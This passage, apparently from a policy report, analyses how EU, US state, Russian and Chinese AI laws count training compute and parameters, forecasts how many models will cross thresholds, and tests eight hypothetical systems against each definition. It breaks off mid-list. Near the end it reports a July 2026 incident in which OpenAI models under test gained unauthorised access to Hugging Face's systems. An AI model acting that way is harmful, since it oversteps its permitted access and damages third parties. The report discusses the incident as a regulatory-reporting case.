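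Another of those changes raised the revenue test for a large frontier developer from $100 million to the current $500 million. New York and Illinois count the combined gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year, so a small laboratory owned by a large retailer would count as large from its first frontier model. An independent laboratory whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 would become a large developer in 2028.

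The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its amended text, repeats California's counting rule. It covers a person who has started to train a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute to exceed the threshold, so a developer can be covered before its training run reaches that amount. The act exempts accredited New York universities when they do academic research on AI models. The text that the Illinois General Assembly considered has the same counting rule, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted law kept the 10^26 threshold.

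### Russia's billion parameters

Russia's threshold is based on the number of parameters, regardless of training compute or method, so a developer can check it from the finished model. Thotahewage and Tarasenko summarize the rule as requiring that the model "contains" at least a billion parameters, which suggests that idle parameters in a sparse model count too.

A model with more parameters can take less compute to train than a smaller one. In the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, while one with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer used far more data. Only the larger model meets the Russian size condition, and only the smaller one reaches the EU's compute indicator for a general-purpose model.

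The Russian definition covers computer programs "or their components", which leaves open how to count the parameters of a product that contains several models. If a program combines four models of 300 million parameters each, its total of 1.2 billion reaches the threshold, but no single model does. A regulator could argue that the total for the whole program counts, while the developer could argue that each component has to meet all six conditions by itself.

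### Two models against every line

Take a dense model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Compare it with a sparse model that has one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The sparse model has more than twice as many parameters but used less than a tenth of the compute. Mistakenly using its total parameters in the formula would give 9.3 × 10^25, which is about 31 times too high and well above the EU's presumption threshold.

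The table assumes that both models generate text and that no other compute counts.

| Line | Dense model, 3.8 × 10^25 | Sparse model, 3.0 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| EU indicator for a general-purpose model: more than 10^23 | Above, by about 380 times | Above, by about 30 times |
| EU presumption of systemic risk: more than 10^25 | Above, by about 3.8 times | Below, at 30% of the line |
| California, New York and Illinois: more than 10^26 | Below, at 38% of the line | Below, at 3% of the line |
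| Russia: at least one billion parameters | Above | Above, on total or active parameters |
| Compute that makes a modifier the provider in the EU | More than about 1.3 × 10^25 | More than about 1.0 × 10^24 |

The dense model's provider would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk, but none of the three American statutes would apply to the model. The sparse model's provider would have only the ordinary duties for general-purpose models. It would be exempt from the technical documentation requirement if it released the model under a free and open-source licence and met the Commission's other conditions for openness. That exemption is not available for models with systemic risk. Both models meet Russia's size condition, so whether they are covered there depends on the other five conditions.

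A company that wants to modify the sparse model has good reason to find out how much compute was used to train it. If the company knows the figure or can work it out from published numbers, as above, it can use up to about 10^24 FLOP on the modification before it becomes a provider, compared with about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a thirtieth as much, if it can't.

A 30% error would not move either model across a threshold. But the formula covers only the basic training run, and the sparse model would cross 10^25 FLOP if another 7 × 10^24 FLOP counted. Whether additional compute counts depends on what each set of rules treats as training.

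### Reinforcement learning

The three state laws explicitly count compute used for reinforcement learning. The EU guidelines reach much the same result through a general rule that providers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly updates its parameters.

It is unsettled how much of the training process to count. Suppose a model with N parameters generates four tokens for every one it is then trained on. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on one takes about 6N, so each token used for training requires about 8N operations for generation and 6N for parameter updates. A developer that counted only the parameter updates would report about 43% of the total.

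Leaving out the discarded attempts would probably undercount compute for the 10^25 threshold, since those attempts also helped to improve the model. The European Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train a reward model, the separate model that scores the attempts, but does not mention the compute used to run it. The state laws refer to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which is broad enough to include the attempts and perhaps the scoring, but none defines the phrase.

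The guidelines use a narrower definition of training compute for the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. For a model without systemic risk, only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts toward that threshold. A developer may therefore need two totals for the same model.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it towards the 10^25 threshold if the data is not publicly accessible, even if the provider later discards some of it. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because a provider may be unable to tell that data from other public data.

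This rule could decide whether the sparse model is presumed to carry systemic risk. Suppose the dense model generated 10 trillion of the sparse model's 15.5 trillion training tokens, which took about 2 × (405 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the data is private, the total rises to about 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. The total for an identical model stays at 3.0 × 10^24 if the data is on a public website. A developer close to the threshold therefore has some incentive to publish its synthetic data, which may be a welcome side effect but has little to do with risk.

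The state laws do not mention synthetic data. Generating it is neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning, and data generation that happens before the "original training run" is hard to describe as part of that run. On the most natural reading, developers can leave the compute used to generate the data out of their count. A regulator could argue that the developer would not have trained the same model without the data.

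### Distillation and merged models

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the parent. It can pass on much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the compute. The EU guidelines count the compute used to generate private training data toward the student's total, but not the compute used to train the parent. The total would therefore include the 8.1 × 10^24 above but not the parent's own 3.8 × 10^25.

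The result changes if the student starts from some of the parent's parameters, because the Commission counts the compute that went into any parameters a developer reuses. It is also unclear how the rules apply when a company distils its own model. The guidelines treat all later development by the same provider as part of one model's life, and they mention distillation as a technique that makes it hard to say where one model ends. On that view, a small version of a frontier model could inherit the large model's systemic-risk status even if its own compute is far below the threshold.

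Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version of the act that the legislature passed in June 2025, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The amended act dropped this clause. A lawyer could still argue that distillation is a "material modification" of the original model, but the deletion makes that argument harder, and a distilled model with entirely new parameters is more naturally a different model. Russia's rule also doesn't depend on the original model. It covers a distilled model that has a billion parameters and meets the other conditions.

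Developers can also merge models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no compute. The Commission adds up the compute used to train each of the merged models. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would therefore produce a model counted at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold for the presumption. But developers often merge variants of the same base model. If the base took 5 × 10^24 FLOP and each of two variants added 10^24, a simple sum gives 1.2 × 10^25 because it counts the base twice. Counting the base once gives 7 × 10^24, which seems the better reading, though the guidelines do not address this case. The state laws have no rule on merged models.

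### Fine-tuning by another company

When a developer fine-tunes its own model, the EU and the states add the fine-tuning compute to the model's total. The hard cases arise when a different company does the fine-tuning.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company modifies it using a further 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold for the EU presumption. But the modification used less than a third of the original compute, so under the guidelines the second company is normally not the provider, and the first did not train the version that exceeded the threshold. Perhaps neither company has to notify the Commission. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the second company as the provider if the model's capabilities changed significantly.

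The same problem comes up in New York if one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 10^25. The new version appears to be a frontier model, because the count includes the original run and modifications to "a preceding foundation model". But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and the second company used only a tenth of the threshold. It would argue that only its own compute matters. The attorney general could reply that the threshold expressly includes the original run, whoever carried it out. The company has the better case, because on the other reading a student who fine-tuned an open frontier model on a laptop would become a frontier developer.

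Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, host or license other developers' models or build applications on them, but it does not include fine-tuning among these activities.

### Compute spent in testing and use

The EU guidelines exclude compute spent on evaluating a model, searching for its weaknesses, and running failed experiments that contributed nothing to the model beyond what the developer's staff learned. The state laws have a similar effect because they count only compute used for training and modification.

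Compute spent on answering users does not count either. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act refers to activities intended to improve a model "prior to deployment", and the state definitions all concern how a model "was trained". A developer can therefore let a model work on a question for an hour instead of a minute, and get much better answers, without adding to the compute that counts toward the threshold. In the EU, the Commission could take the improvement into account when it assesses capability, but the state laws provide no way to do this.

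The line between use and training is less clear when a company trains its next model on answers that the current one gave to customers. These answers are synthetic data, and if they are private, the Commission's rule on generated data would seem to apply. But the company generated them to serve customers and would have used the compute anyway. The guidelines do not specify whether purpose matters. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, counting this compute could add a great deal to the total.

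## How compute and parameter thresholds have aged

A compute threshold stays fixed until someone amends it, but the range of models it covers changes. Developers use more compute every year, so models far behind the frontier eventually cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. They also learn to get the same ability from less compute, which is a reason to lower it, because a capable model can stay below it. By late 2026 there was evidence of both problems.

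### Forecasts of how many models will cross the lines

In April 2025, about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two of them with more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how those numbers will grow by the end of 2028. It draws on 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The database lists models that are notable for reasons such as high training cost, heavy use or record test scores. Kumar and Manning left out 2024 because the database runs some months behind releases.

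They began with the total compute available for AI, which grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year in their median case. That rate is a weighted average of the historical growth in training compute, a factor of 6.3 a year, and an estimate of 3.4 based on chip supply and data-centre building, which they gave three times as much weight. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of the total on training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments, serving users and other work. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in past years. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of the training compute.

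The median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148. Each year is forecast to add more models than the year before.

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) approached the question from the compute used in the largest training run instead of the total. In its median scenario, that figure grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, and the compute used for other models is spread below it as in the past. In the low scenario, companies finish the data centres they are building and then stop increasing their investment. In the high scenario, investors spend about $1 trillion on the largest cluster by 2030 because they expect AI to automate much of the economy.

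| Forecast | Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | – | About 30 (scenarios: 10 and 80) |
| Epoch AI | 2030 | – | 235 (scenarios: 61 and 528) |

Steady growth between Epoch AI's two median figures would give almost 120 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028. This is higher than Kumar and Manning's median but inside their interval. Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

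Neither total is a count of regulated models. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model because the developer made R1 by training V3 further, but a law might treat them separately. Kumar and Manning note that some Chinese models may never be sold in the EU, and that companies that modify other developers' models could add to the total. Both forecasts may also be too high, because they depend partly on outside estimates of training compute, and Anthropic stated in December 2026 that outsiders usually overestimate the compute behind its models.

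Even a much lower count would create a problem for the EU, where the 10^25 line is supposed to identify models that match the most advanced ones. Kumar and Manning expect developers to release only 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. On their median figures, fewer than one in ten of the models above the line at the end of 2028 would be both released that year and that close to the largest run. Providers of new models above the line would still have to notify the European Commission, and the Commission would have to deal with those that contested the presumption. Kumar and Manning warn that governments that underestimate the numbers may hire too few staff or burden too many companies.

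A growing number of frontier models is less of a problem for the American state laws, because their heavier duties depend on the developer's revenue as well as the model's compute. A company that releases ten frontier models still counts as one large frontier developer.

### Frontier models that used less than 10^26

Epoch AI's first entry above 10^26 operations was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. Kaplan explained that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capability.

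The article, published on 4 December, also contains a prediction, described in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account from a Chinese technology outlet. As AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. But a company can use a lot of compute to find a better method and then need only a modest training run to apply it. The thresholds in the state laws cover the compute used in that run but not in the experiments that made it efficient.

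Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure on X that day and added that many of the models had used considerably less than 10^26. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that a 10^26 threshold can miss capable models and had already left the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, outside regulation. Labs usually keep their training compute totals secret from competitors. McCandlish accepted that publishing them had a drawback but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

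*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes McCandlish's clarification that the low totals include post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text. The low totals therefore do not result from leaving out reinforcement learning.

Neither Kaplan nor McCandlish gave a compute total for any model or listed the models above 10^26. The largest models could exceed 10^26 even if "most" do not. The disclosure also covers only released models, and by November Anthropic had built three that it had not released, the best of which scored well above its public models on the company's own capability index. Anthropic's totals may also differ from a legal total, since the EU guidelines include the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

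Under California's law, a single model above 10^26 operations is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, even if most of its models are smaller. But the duty to publish a transparency report arises when a developer releases a new *frontier model*, so a Claude model below the threshold does not trigger it, however capable the model is.

### What a sixfold gain each year does to a threshold

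Ho and colleagues, whose capability scale also provides a way to measure algorithmic progress, put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. A developer who wants to match an existing model would then need a sixth as much compute after one year. If a result takes C₀ operations now, the compute needed after t years is:

C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold each year, a result that takes 10^26 operations now would take 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. The compute needed would fall tenfold in log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months. A company could then match a model trained at the American threshold of 10^26 operations with one trained at the EU threshold of 10^25.

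The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute for the same result after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |

Ho and colleagues describe their estimates as higher than those of earlier work, though broadly consistent with it. They treat capability as a single number, although the gain in coding may differ from the gain in medicine. Any such estimate also depends on how much compute each model is thought to have used. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models by more than that of older ones, the true gain has been faster than estimated.

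The rate of efficiency improvement may not be constant either. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly they predict text before the later stages of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. This doesn't mean that efficiency improved seven times faster, because extra compute also lowers the loss, OpenAI measured it only on its own code, and 机器之心 reports that METR's analysis found no equal acceleration in general capability. Still, the change makes it risky to assume that a rate measured in 2025 will hold for the lifetime of a statute.

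A legislator can use the formula to work out when other developers could reach today's level, but the frontier will have moved by then. Suppose two developers have equally good methods and both start with training runs of 10^26 operations. One stays at that level, and the other multiplies its training compute by 4.6 each year. After two years the second developer is using 21 times as much compute and should have the better model. Kaplan's prediction about staying at the frontier therefore requires another assumption, such as that the developer has methods its rivals lack or that the benefit from extra compute is shrinking.

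Whether a fixed threshold becomes too high or too low also depends on the law's purpose. If legislators are worried about a specific ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, models with that ability remain dangerous after better ones appear, and the threshold should fall as developers become more efficient. If legislators want to supervise only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise with the compute that new models use, so that older ones drop out. A law with both aims will probably need more than one threshold.

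### The dispute over lowering the American line to 10^25

Anthropic supported California's SB 53 but called its threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do, though it cannot see their figures. The change would probably bring more Claude models under the rules, which McCandlish considers reasonable. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, not only the size of a training run.

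A draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked to the press in October. Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, described it as a translation of the company's published policy framework into legislative language. He said Anthropic had shown it to a few congressional offices that wanted to see the framework as a bill (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

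David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the draft bill on 17 October in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening, in which Sacks said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs of leading models. He also argued that the largest laboratories could afford compliance more easily than smaller firms and independent developers, which would give those laboratories a competitive advantage.

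Sacks is right that a start-up can reach 10^25 operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which a company could pay from a single round of investment. A run of 10^26 would cost about $140 million. Both costs fall as chips improve, so each year more companies can afford to cross either threshold.

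The lower threshold would also make less difference over time to how many models are covered. In April 2025 there were about 15 times as many public models above 10^25 as above 10^26. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that there will be only twice as many at the end of 2028, because so many models will have passed both thresholds. If rules that apply at 10^25 would be too much for start-ups in 2026, rules that apply at 10^26 may be too much for them in 2029.

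A revenue test would answer the objection more directly than a higher compute threshold. A federal law could copy California's $500 million test, or exempt small companies completely, and still set its compute threshold at 10^25. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's recommendation concerns large developers, so its reach depends largely on how the bill defines them. But Sacks's "eventually" would apply to a revenue threshold too, because industry growth and inflation will push more companies past $500 million.

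Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold by a factor of ten would offset only about 15 months of progress if efficiency improves sixfold each year. The case for 10^25 is strong if Congress expects to review the threshold soon afterwards, but much weaker if it has to last a decade.

### Can leading models be at 10^27 and below 10^26?

Sacks's figure for leading models is at least ten times higher than the totals Anthropic disclosed for most of its own models. Past growth makes 10^27 plausible for the largest runs. If the largest run used 10^26 in February 2025 and that maximum grew by a factor of 4.6 a year, it would have reached about 1.5 × 10^27 by December 2026. This is an extrapolation, and the laboratories that might have trained such a model do not usually publish their totals.

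Anthropic's own largest models may also be above 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's statement is consistent with larger totals for Mythos and Fable, its strongest lines, and probably for Opus 5.5. Nesov guesses 3 × 10^26 for the first Fable 5 and around 1.5 × 10^27 for the next big model, whose training Anthropic has delayed to January 2027. If these guesses are right, Anthropic has yet to train a model at the level Sacks described. But they are one commenter's guesses, and Nesov had just reconsidered an estimate for the Opus 4 models that looked about four times too high after Anthropic's disclosure.

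Differences in what people count may explain part of the gap. Chips perform more operations per second when they work with shorter, less precise numbers. Nesov had assumed 8-bit numbers for the Opus 4 models and now thinks Anthropic may have used 16-bit ones. Estimates based on a company's chips can therefore differ widely for the same months of training. SB 53 counts every operation equally, so a developer that switches to shorter numbers and performs more operations moves closer to the threshold without necessarily getting a better model.

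Both figures can therefore be true, but they support different conclusions. 10^27 may be the most compute any developer has used, while Anthropic's disclosure concerns how little a developer needs to advance the frontier. The models that Kaplan and McCandlish described are within a factor of ten of 10^25, and often much closer, so Sacks's factor of 100 makes the proposed line look further from frontier work than it is for those models. Nesov still sees some use for a compute line. If the first Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 and the methods that became available in 2026 reduce the compute needed by a factor of three, an equally good model would still take about 10^26.

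The same figures are a reason not to tie a threshold to the largest training run, which Kumar and Manning examined as an alternative to a fixed number. A threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would keep the number of models covered near 15 a year. But if the largest run is now 10^27, the threshold would be 10^26, and most of the Claude models of 2026 would be below it. A regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may be keeping secret.

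### Why one billion parameters ages differently

Russia's threshold of one billion parameters was already low when the legislature adopted it. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019. By May 2025 Epoch AI had counted at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, the training compute that the European Commission associates with a billion parameters. This count is only a rough guide to how many models meet Russia's threshold, but it puts the number at least in the hundreds.

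A threshold of one billion parameters is low enough to keep covering frontier models for some time. If developers turn a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency into equal cuts in parameters and training data, the number of parameters needed for the same result falls by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, each year. At that rate, the number needed to match a dense model with 405 billion parameters would reach one billion in six to seven years, whereas the compute needed would fall tenfold in 15 months. The parameter count could reach one billion much sooner if developers train small models on far more data, as they already do to make models cheap to run.

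For now, the size condition excludes only the smallest models. Most other exclusions depend on the condition on human-level results, along with criteria such as use for many different tasks. The human-level condition gets easier to meet as small models improve. Suppose a phone maker sells a model with three billion parameters that drafts messages, summarises articles and translates. The first version's results are plainly worse than a person's, and the company advertises it as a rough aid. Two years later, a new version of the same size translates and summarises as well as most people, and the company advertises it that way. With no change to the statute, the second version could be a large foundation model under Russian law although the first was not.

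This kind of over-inclusion burdens a developer less in Russia than it would in the EU, because the heavier duties apply only to sovereign and national models. But the duty to tell users who owns a model's output could gradually extend to small models that the deputies probably did not mean by "large".

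## Eight systems tested against each set of rules

Every set of rules treats a large public chatbot as AI. They disagree about models that are cheap to train, do only one job or are still in the laboratory, and about older software that does work people used to do. The eight examples below use invented figures, and all except the last are open to the public:

1. A frontier chatbot trained with 3 × 10^26 operations.
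2. A frontier chatbot that performs equally well but took only 6 × 10^25 operations to train.
3. A reasoning model with 300 million parameters that writes solutions to mathematics problems better than most graduates and can do little else.
4. A program with 100 million parameters that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its chemical sequence. It learned from structures that scientists had already worked out.
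5. A chess engine that searches ahead and scores positions by rules its programmers wrote.
6. A credit scorer that applies logistic regression to 20 facts about each applicant.
7. A travel-booking agent made of four models with 300 million parameters each.
8. A frontier model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations that only its developer's staff can use, because they are still testing it.

The table below applies the scope definitions, so a "yes" means only that the system counts as AI. California defines an "artificial intelligence model" in nearly the OECD's words, so the OECD column is a fair guide to California's definition too.

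| System | Russia | EU | US: section 238(g) | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, 3 × 10^26 | Yes: human-level results | Yes: "infers" | Yes: learns from data | Yes: "infers" |
| Chatbot, 6 × 10^25 | Yes: human-level results | Yes: "infers" | Yes: learns from data | Yes: "infers" |
| Mathematics model | Yes: "specific tasks" are enough | Yes: "infers" | Yes: learns from data | Yes: "infers" |
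| Protein predictor | Probably: "self-learning" | Yes: "infers" | Yes: learns from data | Yes: "infers" |
| Chess engine | Doubtful: "predetermined algorithm" | No, in the Commission's view: "classical heuristics" | Yes: human-like "planning" | Yes, as the OECD reads "infers" |
| Credit scorer | Probably, if it matches a loan officer | Disputed: "basic data processing" | Yes: learns from data | Probably: "infers" |
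| Agent | Yes, if its results are human-level | Yes: "infers" | Yes: "software agent" | Yes: "infers" |
| Model in testing | Yes: human-level results | Yes: "infers" | Yes: learns from data | Yes: "infers" |

The next table shows which systems fall into a regulated category. It leaves out the federal and OECD definitions, which have no such category for developers.

| System | Russia: large foundation model | EU: main category | California: frontier model | China: generative AI service |
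|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, 3 × 10^26 | Yes: meets all the conditions | General-purpose, presumed systemic risk | Yes: above 10^26 | Yes: content for the public |
| Chatbot, 6 × 10^25 | Yes: meets all the conditions | General-purpose, presumed systemic risk | No: below 10^26 | Yes: content for the public |
| Mathematics model | No: under one billion parameters | None: too narrow | No: compute and range of tasks | Yes: generates text |
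| Protein predictor | No: size and range of tasks | None: too narrow | No: compute and range of tasks | Doubtful: structures may not be "content" |
| Chess engine | No: not trained on datasets | None | No: not trained on "a broad data set" | No: only plays moves |
| Credit scorer | No: 21 parameters | High-risk, if it is an AI system | No: one task | No: only scores people |
| Agent | Probably not: no basis for other software | Transparency duties | No: compute | Probably: writes messages |
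| Model in testing | Arguable: use for many tasks | Not yet, though notification may be due | Yes: release not required | No: not offered to the public |

### Two equally good chatbots

Only the American state laws treat the two chatbots differently. Anthropic already builds models like the cheaper one, according to McCandlish's disclosure about Claude, which IT之家 reported. If one company had trained both chatbots, most of its duties under those laws would apply only to the larger one. For example, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans a developer from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk from its *frontier models*. A false claim about the cheaper chatbot's risks would not break that rule, though it might break other laws.

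### The chess engine

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mainly by searching through positions and scoring them with rules its designers had written. It would easily meet a test based only on human-level results, but the European Commission's guidelines exclude chess programs of this type from the EU definition.

The same guidelines weaken the exclusion. They list "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that enable a system to infer, and a chess engine is a search program. Under the guidelines, no automatic determination or exhaustive list is possible, so a company with a similar program would still have to examine how it works. Deep Blue is also not a pure example, since its designers let statistics from past grandmaster games influence some of its moves.

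On the Commission's reading, a routine update can turn ordinary software into an AI system, even though the product still does the same job. Stockfish, a free chess engine, had such an update in 2020, when it added a small neural network to help score positions. The OECD's definition is worded almost the same as the EU's, but the OECD counts Deep Blue as AI, so a developer cannot tell from the text alone whether a program qualifies.

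Congress's two definitions may also conflict over a chess engine with hand-written rules. Section 238(g) covers systems that solve tasks requiring human-like planning, and chess is such a task. The 2020 act requires a system to build models through automated analysis, which the engine arguably does not do. In Russia the dispute would be over the phrase "search for solutions without a predetermined algorithm", because the engine follows a fixed procedure to find moves that nobody chose in advance.

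A chess company has no duties under any of these laws, but the chess example could affect people on a waiting list for public housing. If a city ranked them with a search program and hand-written scores, it could cite the example to argue that the EU's high-risk rules do not apply.

### The protein predictor

Scientists determine the shape of a protein by experiment rather than by thought alone. This can take months, while a predictor needs minutes or hours. The predictor far exceeds what an unaided person could do, but compared with laboratory results it does well on some proteins and badly on others. A Russian court would have to decide whether the "human result" means what an unaided person could do or what scientists find by experiment.

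It would also have to find a human cognitive function that the program imitates. The best candidate is self-learning, which the Russian definition mentions in a parenthesis. If learning from data is enough, the predictor qualifies, but so does almost every program built with machine learning, and the imitation test excludes very little. Kazakhstan's definition has no such parenthesis, so the same program could be AI in Russia and not in Kazakhstan.

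Size is a less reliable reason for excluding these programs from Russia's regulated category. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has fewer than 100 million parameters, but Meta's ESMFold relies on a protein language model with billions. ESMFold would still be excluded because it does not perform a large number of different tasks.

In the EU, the predictor is an AI system because it learned from data. The same applies to a trained model that replaces a laboratory's physics simulation, but a model that only speeds up an established simulation may not count, because the Commission excludes that use of machine learning.

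California's result is harder to justify given the law's purpose. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons, but a specialised biological model is excluded however much compute its developer used, because the law covers only foundation models, which must be "designed for generality of output". Legislators mainly worried about biological risks would need a separate category for such models.

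### The credit scorer

Whether logistic regression counts as AI matters in practice only in the EU. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, so a lender whose regression counts as AI will need risk controls and a conformity assessment from 2 December 2027. Elsewhere the credit scorer is clearly outside the regulated category. It has 21 parameters, one for each of its 20 facts and one constant, while Russia's minimum is a billion. It also generates no content, so China's measures don't cover it.

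The same annex makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. If the lender used the same formula to flag suspicious applications, that use would not be high-risk under the credit entry, even if regression counts as AI. A lender can rely on this exception with more confidence than on the disputed passage about regression in the Commission's guidelines.

### The mathematics model and the agent

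The mathematics model outperforms most graduates, but it is too small for Russia's category and too narrow for the EU's and California's. China's measures are the only ones in the second table that clearly cover it, because they depend on what a service generates and who can use it. This approach makes sense for controlling what the public reads. Leaving models out matters more in a law against dangerous capabilities, because a small specialised model could be very good at the one task legislators fear.

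Even if a Russian regulator reached the threshold by adding up the parameters of the agent's four models, the developer would have another defence. The bill's definition, as the Moscow City News Agency reproduced it, requires the program to be a basis for creating and refining other software, and a finished travel agent does not meet that requirement.

In the EU, Article 50 requires the agent's provider to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The Commission's rule on merged models does not apply because the agent keeps its models separate, so its provider is unlikely to meet the thresholds for general-purpose models.

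California's wording leaves more room for dispute, because it defines an AI *model* as a machine-based *system*. Suppose a company built an agent from four large models, each trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. The attorney general could argue that the agent is itself one model, trained with 1.6 × 10^26. The company could reply that the act counts compute for "the original training run", and that the agent was not trained in a single run. The company's reading is more natural, but it would let a developer easily stay below the threshold by dividing one powerful system into several models.

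### The model in testing and the July 2026 incident

California's law can apply before a model is released. A large developer's safety framework must cover risks from internal use of its frontier models, and the developer must send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state, every three months by default. The incident reporting rules also apply whether or not a model has been released.

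In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and that OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. Commentators agree that California's law probably did not require a report, but give different reasons.

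IT之家 reported that McCandlish blamed the compute threshold. The threshold could have exempted OpenAI from reporting the incident, because the act requires incident reports only for frontier models and merely encourages them for other foundation models. OpenAI would have had no duty to report if all the models involved had used no more than 10^26 operations, but a single model above that threshold would have brought the incident under the reporting provision. The account includes no compute totals for the models, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data.

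The stage of development is a weaker explanation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) emphasises OpenAI's wish to extend the law to models still in training. But the state's incident reports must indicate whether an incident was "associated with internal use of a frontier model", which would make no sense if the law exempted internal models. The law may still not cover a model halfway through its training run, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

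The definition of a "critical safety incident" was a more serious obstacle. It has four categories:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, meaning one on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
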